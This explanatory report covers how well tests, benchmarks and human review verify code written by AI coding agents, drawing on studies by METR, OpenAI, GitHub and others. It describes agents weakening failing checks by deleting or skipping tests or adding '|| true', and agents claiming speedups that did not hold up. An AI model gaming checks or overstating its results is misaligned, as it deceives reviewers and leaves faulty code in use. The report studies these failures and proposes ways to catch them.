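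Coverage is the share of the code that the tests run. High coverage offers little reassurance here, because the wrong test above runs all of `session_expired`. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) warns that coverage measured on buggy code doesn't necessarily indicate whether the tests will catch the bug.

Some tests check very little. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined agents' edits to 86,156 test files on GitHub and found that 80.2% added weak checks of the code's output or none. That figure probably makes agents look worse than they are, because an edited file may already have contained good checks. Among newly created test files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

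Banik and colleagues also sorted the checks by matching text patterns, which doesn't show whether a check is correct. They counted a plain true-or-false assertion as weak, so a correct test of `session_expired` would probably count as weak. A test that compares a price with the wrong number would count as strong.

### Whether maintainers would merge code that passes

In METR's first comparison of test results with a full review, *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes, they judged that none was ready to merge.

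Four of those 15 had passed the tests. One still got the core functionality wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or incorrect documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. The repair estimates were rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects.

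The 2026 study used actual maintainers and more patches. Its tests came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, an agent receives the text of a real issue, such as a bug report, and the code as it stood at the time. The benchmark runs hidden tests on the agent's patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and others check that unrelated features still work. The tests come from the human fix, so the agent can't have written its own mistakes into them.

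METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches across 95 issues. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, a documentation generator, and one on pytest, a testing tool. They decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

METR told the maintainers that some patches were human-written, but not which ones. They may have guessed in some cases, because AI-written code can have a recognizable style and a maintainer might remember a fix the project had already merged.

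As a control, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all of these, but the maintainers accepted only 68% the second time. A single maintainer's decision is therefore a noisy measure of whether code is good enough. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

On average, the models' automated test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted scores from maintainers, and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted ones. METR's figures imply that maintainers accepted just under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

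The comparison with human patches is uneven. The human code was the final version, usually after feedback from reviewers, while each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. But it also helped the agents by removing their leftover debugging files and telling maintainers to ignore missing tests.

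The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't fix the issue or had bugs, broke other code, or were poorly written or ignored the project's standards. Functional tests aren't meant to catch poor style, so rejections for style don't show whether the code works. But maintainers also reported functional failures in patches that had passed the tests. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also had more passing patches that maintainers rejected for functional failures. Later Claude models did better, and more of their remaining rejections were for code quality.

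METR tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All are now old, and METR acknowledges that newer models might produce different results. A newer figure, available second-hand, comes from Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest part of a benchmark whose standards came from more than 20 open-source maintainers. That was the best score of any model, but the tasks were deliberately hard, so the score can't be compared with METR's results.

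### When the tests reject correct code

Tests can also be wrong in the other direction. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
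|---|---|
| The tests insist on a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the problem description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One problem was to make a tool read Python's type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the original developer happened to create but the description never mentioned. A correct solution that used any other name would fail before the tests checked any diagrams. Another problem described one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

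In its summary, OpenAI describes all 59.4% as having tests that reject correct solutions, but its detailed account also includes faulty problem descriptions. The figure covers only problems that o3 struggled with, where flawed tests are most likely to turn up. OpenAI found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, and there may be more among those it didn't audit.

METR found fewer valid patches among those that failed the tests. Maintainers in its study reviewed 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible because METR's sample was small and not random, and an agent that fails an unfair test may have written bad code anyway.

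OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some tests are too strict, while others cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers who reviewed the tasks chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark.

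These audits took several engineers per problem, and few projects could spare that many to check their own tests. But a reviewer can still ask where a test's expected result came from before treating a failure as proof of a bug. Otherwise an agent may rewrite correct code to pass a test that nobody has checked.

### Duplicated code and weakened checks

Suppose an agent needs to know whether a session has expired in the mobile version of the service, and writes a new function instead of calling `session_expired`. If both functions are correct, every test will pass. A year later the team shortens the limit to 20 minutes in one function and forgets the other.

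In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of duplication in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model that converts each function into a list of numbers, so functions that do similar things get similar numbers even if they are worded differently. They scored each pull request by the closest match between any new function and any existing one. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a statistically significant difference.

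The scores are low for a best match across an entire codebase, possibly because many pull requests added no functions and scored zero. If so, part of the difference could reflect how often agents add any functions. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that one project may not represent others.

Huang and colleagues also used software to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral, joyful or sad, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. They suggest that reviewers lower their guard because the code looks plausible. That may be true, but a polite request to reuse an existing function would also count as neutral, and people may get less annoyed with an agent than with a colleague. The study didn't check whether reviewers had noticed the duplicates.

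GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites this research as showing that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code, which goes further than the evidence. Common sense better supports its practical advice that reviewers search the codebase for an equivalent whenever an agent adds a helper function, and require the author to merge the two.

GitHub also warns that an agent whose change fails the automated checks can weaken the checks to make them pass. It might delete a test, mark it as skipped, or add `|| true` to the command that runs the tests, so that the command always reports success. GitHub doesn't say how often agents do this. It advises reviewers to look at changes to tests and workflow files before other code, and to refuse anything that weakens a check unless the author can justify it.

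A project's risk rules can make a deleted test easier to miss. The prototype of the Agent Governance Manifest classes workflow files as critical but tests as medium risk. Deleting the one test that would catch a faulty `and` in login code is about as dangerous as writing the faulty `and`, so tests that protect login code should probably have the same risk level as the code.

### Why "merged" doesn't mean "verified"

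Researchers often treat a merged change as a success and a rejected one as a failure, because GitHub records both outcomes automatically. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 717 agent pull requests to see what had led to each decision:

| Outcome | What the record showed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected (353) | A clear failure by the agent | 35.7% |
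| | A reason to do with workflow, such as a duplicate or an inactive request | 31.2% |
| | No visible reason | 33.1% |
| Merged (364) | No visible round of feedback and revision, and no edits by a reviewer | 79.1% |
| | Feedback that the agent acted on, or edits by a reviewer | 15.4% |
| | Unclear | 5.5% |

Changes are often rejected for reasons unrelated to whether the code works. Merged changes are harder to interpret. In the sample, 165 of Codex's 167 merged changes showed no feedback loop, which could mean that its code was excellent, that its tasks were easy, or that few people looked closely.

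Rerunning merged code gives a better idea of how reliable approval is. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 30 merged agent changes that were supposed to make software faster. All 30 included a change to the project's tests. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less, and nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

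Reviewers accepted many claims about speed that didn't hold up, even though speed is fairly easy to measure. In one case, an agent reported cutting a scheduling calculation from six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Two maintainers approved the change and merged it 1.1 hours after it was opened, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. Slow code is rarely as harmful as a broken login, though, and a change in behavior isn't always a bug.

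Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 performance fixes and found that those with tests were no more likely to be accepted than those without. The share of earlier agent changes a project had merged was a much better predictor. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Some of the projects with higher acceptance rates may have received better code, but a merge evidently depends on much more than whether the change works as described.

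### Stronger evidence

It helps to have someone write the tests from the original request, without seeing the new code. A person or a second agent who has read only the team's rule can't copy the `and`. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), tests caught more faults when their expected results came from a written description of the intended behavior. These tests still weren't reliable, and the study concludes that people need to validate the expected results.

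Independent tests don't inherit the code's mistake, but they may not cover everything. SWE-bench's hidden tests were also independent of the agents, and maintainers still found bugs in patches that passed them. A reviewer also has to check that the request was clear. If it said only "add a 30-minute limit to the 12-hour one", two agents could misread it in the same way.

Another useful check is to run each new test on the old code. A test that fails before the change and passes afterwards must depend on something the change did. GitHub recommends requiring such a test for any substantial change to a program's logic.

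This requirement would have exposed the problem with the login edit. The two original tests and the mistaken third one all pass on the old code, so none of them shows that the change added an inactivity limit, and the agent would have to write another. The faulty edit differs from the old code only for sessions that are over 12 hours old and recently active, which the old code ended and the new code keeps open. Any test of this function that fails before the edit and passes after it must therefore require a session to stay open beyond 12 hours. A reviewer who compares that expectation with the team's rule has a good chance of seeing the contradiction.

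Someone still has to read the test, because the software would accept it. They should also check why it failed on the old code. A test that fails because a function doesn't exist yet, as with `get_annotation`, is weak evidence that the new behavior is right.

Agents can write good tests of this kind when they know what the bug is. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model that had seen a description of each bug and its fix wrote tests that caught 20 of 29 known bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught five. The comparison isn't fair, as the paper notes, because the people who wrote those tests didn't know about the bugs. Still, the result suggests that it's worth asking an agent for a regression test as part of a bug fix.

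Ordinary tests check one example at a time. In property-based testing, a person or an agent instead states a rule that should hold for a whole range of inputs, and software generates many inputs to try to break it. For the login edit, the rules might be:

- A session that has been idle for more than 30 minutes has expired, whatever its age.
- A session that is more than 12 hours old has expired, however active the user is.

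The software would probably find a session that breaks the first rule within a few attempts, without anybody having to think of the case of 40 idle minutes. But a reviewer has to check that the rules are correct and complete. A function that signs everybody out immediately would also satisfy these two rules, so the project needs a third rule about when a session must stay open. The reviewer should also check that the generated inputs include the important cases, such as old sessions with recent activity.

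A formal proof covers every input that the specification describes, not just a large sample. As with the verification agents proposed earlier, someone still has to check that the specification matches what the team wanted.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the rest of the program. Suppose the function is correct, with `or`, and the agent proves that it ends every session whose `last_active` time is more than 30 minutes ago. If the web page checks the server for new messages every minute, and the server counts each check as activity, an abandoned session will never appear idle. It will stay open for the full 12 hours, and the proof will still be valid. Whoever approves the specification therefore has to ask what the server counts as activity.

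## Review when there is more code than reviewers can read

Coding agents have greatly increased the number of changes that need review. For each change, a reviewer has to run the new test on the old code and compare the edit with the original request, which take a few minutes each. In the largest study of the problem, the time from submission to approval rose by 56% after firms adopted coding agents. At one company that set out to double its output, reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes, and nearly a third of the changes got no human review.

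### When the changes double and the hours don't

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week to review 80 changes, or 30 minutes for each. Suppose also that a reviewer needs 10 of those minutes to understand the change's purpose and the surrounding code, which leaves 20 minutes to check the edit.

Agents then double the number of changes to 160. Each one now gets 15 minutes, but finding one's bearings still takes 10, so the time for checking falls from 20 minutes to five. The team has a few ways to respond:

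| Response (invented numbers) | Changes a person reviews | Minutes per reviewed change | Minutes left for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed, before the increase | 80 of 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Review everything faster | 160 of 160 | 15 | 5 |
| Review related changes in pairs | 160 of 160 | 15 | 10 |
| Use AI summaries that halve the preparation | 160 of 160 | 15 | 10 |
| Skip half of the changes | 80 of 160 | 30 | 20 |

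Giving every change its old 20 minutes of checking would take 80 hours, unless batching or summaries saved some preparation.

Skipping half of the changes and reviewing the rest carefully can catch more defects than skimming all of them. If a 30-minute review catches 50% of defects and a 15-minute review catches 30%, skipping catches more overall when the half that people read contains over 60% of the defects. A random half would contain about 50%, but the half that Meta's Diff Risk Score rated riskier contained 88.5% of incident-causing changes. A team without a good way to rank changes has much less reason to skip any.

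### Slower reviews at 655 firms

A firm can add reviewer hours by moving people from writing code to reading it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied what firms did. The November version, which Woodruff (2026) summarizes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. The events include GitHub activity, calendar entries and tasks in the work-tracking program Jira.

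The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes at other firms. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains that they dated each firm's adoption from direct measures of AI use and from GitHub activity. The comparison removes trends that affect every firm equally, but not the effect of something else a firm did when it adopted the tools, such as setting tighter deadlines.

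| Measure | Change after a firm adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review time | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Resolved Jira tasks | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Labor spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labor spent on review | +43.4% |

(The total time rose by less than either of its parts, so these are presumably separate estimates.)

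The figure for finished work is the least settled. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that an earlier version, with data to March 2026, found no significant change in it. Tasks hadn't become larger or more complex either, so that doesn't explain why finished work didn't rise significantly along with the amount of code.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap between code and finished software. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage didn't. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in general, of which review is only one.

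Woodruff had expected overloaded reviewers to approve changes without properly checking them, but he changed his mind after reading Chen and Stratton's paper. Bug reports per developer didn't rise significantly after AI adoption, and he concludes that reviewers are reading more carefully and catching the extra mistakes.

That may be too generous. Review labor rose by 43.4% and the number of changes by 35.7%, so if the two estimates can be combined, labor per change rose by only about 6%. Labor per line of code stayed about the same. The firms seem to have kept up mainly by assigning more people or hours to review.

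AI agents may also account for much of the rise in comments. In the earlier version, comments per change rose by 35%, and AI agents wrote about 23% of all review comments. If the count includes AI comments and there were hardly any before adoption, human comments per change rose by only about 4%. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) provides better evidence of careful reading. It reports that the share of changes that human reviewers sent back for corrections almost doubled.

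Firms may also run out of suitable reviewers. In 82.8% of the reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. Newly hired engineers don't know it yet, and developers who let agents write it may not learn it well either.

The data come from customers of Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering organizations. As Woodruff points out, these customers are probably more disciplined than the average firm.

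### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a single mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged changes per person within a year. The researchers analyzed 196,212 changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer made 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably accounts for only part of this increase. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI led to a 1.46-fold increase, though developers chose when to start using the tools.

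The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human reviews also became thinner. The share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved silently stayed at around 50%. Because the total tripled, it helps to convert these percentages into rough numbers:

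| Human review | Per 100 changes before | Per 310 changes after |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more changes than before, so they don't seem to have been putting in less effort. But about nine times as many changes as before received no human review.

Most of those must have been AI-written, since the company labeled about 90% of its changes that way by the end. Changes with the AI label were no less likely to get a human review than similar changes without it.

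Public repositories don't provide a comparable figure. Most merged agent changes in the sample by Peralta and colleagues had no visible feedback loop or reviewer edits, but someone may have read and approved them without commenting. Platform Engineering (2026) reported in March that, according to a Jellyfish speaker, no company in Jellyfish's data let agents ship code directly to production. Many changes could still go unread at those companies, because a person can merge a change without reviewing it.

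The company's changes took longer to merge during 2025, then sped up again in 2026 because fewer of them received written comments, which slow a change down. Changes that did receive comments were still slower than before the rush, when 90% of those that merged did so within about 63 hours. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

A manager who tracks only the time to merge would think review had become more efficient. Firms will have a strong incentive to make this mistake. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, which Woodruff describes, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, but 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff worries that firms will pursue the larger increase by automatically approving more changes.

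### Whether flat revert rates mean that quality held

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undo an earlier one fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-written change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were busier in general. The researchers also call the merge rate stable, although it fell from 91% to 85%.

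A low revert rate is weak evidence about defects that people don't notice quickly. If a change breaks the home page, somebody will undo it within hours. The faulty login edit could survive for months, and the developer who found it would probably correct it in a new change, which would count as a bug fix, not a revert.

Bug fixes increased faster than other work. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, but only 1.8 times as many changes overall. The extra fixes may have repaired faulty AI-written code, or developers may have had more time for old bugs, but the company's data can't show which.

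Rapid growth also makes the revert rate look better, because the reverts in any month are of changes made earlier, when volume was lower. If volume tripled steadily over a year and every revert came six months late, the rate would fall by over 40% without any improvement in the code. Most reverts probably come much sooner, so the real distortion is smaller. But it is greatest for defects that take longest to surface, and the share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025, only five months before the data ended.

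So quality didn't collapse, but some defects may not have surfaced yet. Studies of many companies also suggest a modest decline in quality so far. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, another analytics vendor, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes and had 9% more bugs. According to *Beyond Code Generation*, a 2025 study by DORA linked AI adoption to less stable software delivery.

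A random audit would help here, as it would at Meta, if it compared year-old changes of similar risk with and without human review.

### How reviewers ration their attention

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, while 22% said it had become easier. Nearly half (47%) said their reviews fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before, and 19% said this happened less often.

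The survey asked 616 people how they divide their attention:

| Strategy | Share who used it |
|---|---|
| Concentrate on selected parts of a change | 57% |
| Look at a change briefly, then review it in depth, wait or skip it | 41% |
| Sort the queue by importance or by where they can help most | 40% |
| Leave out minor comments | 38% |
| Match their attention to the risk | 36% |
| Spend more time on review | 34% |
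| Review a smaller part of the codebase | 30% |
| Review related changes together | 21% |

Most of these strategies involve reading some code less carefully, so they work only if reviewers choose that code well. The newcomers working without Gherald ranked changes barely better than chance, though someone who reviews the same code every week should do better.

AI reviewers haven't solved the problem of keeping up with the volume of code. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI for review, and they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't, though this may be because overloaded people are more likely to try it. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), but 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

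In the survey, 71% of respondents also agreed that they now concentrate more on matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. This makes sense if software reliably catches the small mistakes. But one interviewee said they check every conditional when they know a person wrote the code. If they relax that habit for AI-written code, they could easily miss the `and` in the login edit. Another interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team realized only after merging it.

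These reports come from one company, and only about 9% of those invited responded to the survey. Nobody measured whether any of the strategies helped reviewers find more defects.

### Moving the effort elsewhere

The loss may be smaller than it looks, because much of review was already a formality. Reviewers at the company studied by He and colleagues approved about half of all changes without a comment before the mandate, and so did reviewers at Vercel before its policy. Some of them may have read carefully and found nothing to say, but if many barely looked, an AI reviewer could replace them without much harm.

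The problem with this argument is that the share of the company's changes reviewed with comments fell, while the share approved silently held steady. The reviews with comments were the ones in which a person had most clearly engaged with the code.

A better version of the argument is that people should put their effort into design, tests and staged release, where a team gives a new version to a small share of users first. Reviewers also favor earlier checks. When Newman and colleagues asked them which measures helped most, 27% chose having authors review their own changes before submission, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. These are opinions, though, and tests have the weaknesses that METR's maintainers exposed.

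The later stages can also become overloaded. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* argues that product decisions, design reviews, quality checks and release processes were always what limited delivery. It cites data on 28 million automated workflows showing much activity on unfinished features but flat or declining throughput on the main version of the code.

When people read less code, the team also loses shared knowledge, a loss that worried Meta. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* describes this knowledge as a side effect of reading each other's changes. Without it, fewer people may be able to judge a design or notice a missing test.

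Staged release has the least evidence of the options here. Newman and colleagues didn't include it in the 14 organizational and workflow measures they asked about, and Meta's holiday policy held back risky changes rather than releasing them gradually. Staged release should still limit the damage from failures that show up quickly. If the team released the login edit to 1% of users, a crash would be obvious within minutes, but an abandoned session that stayed open would look like normal use.
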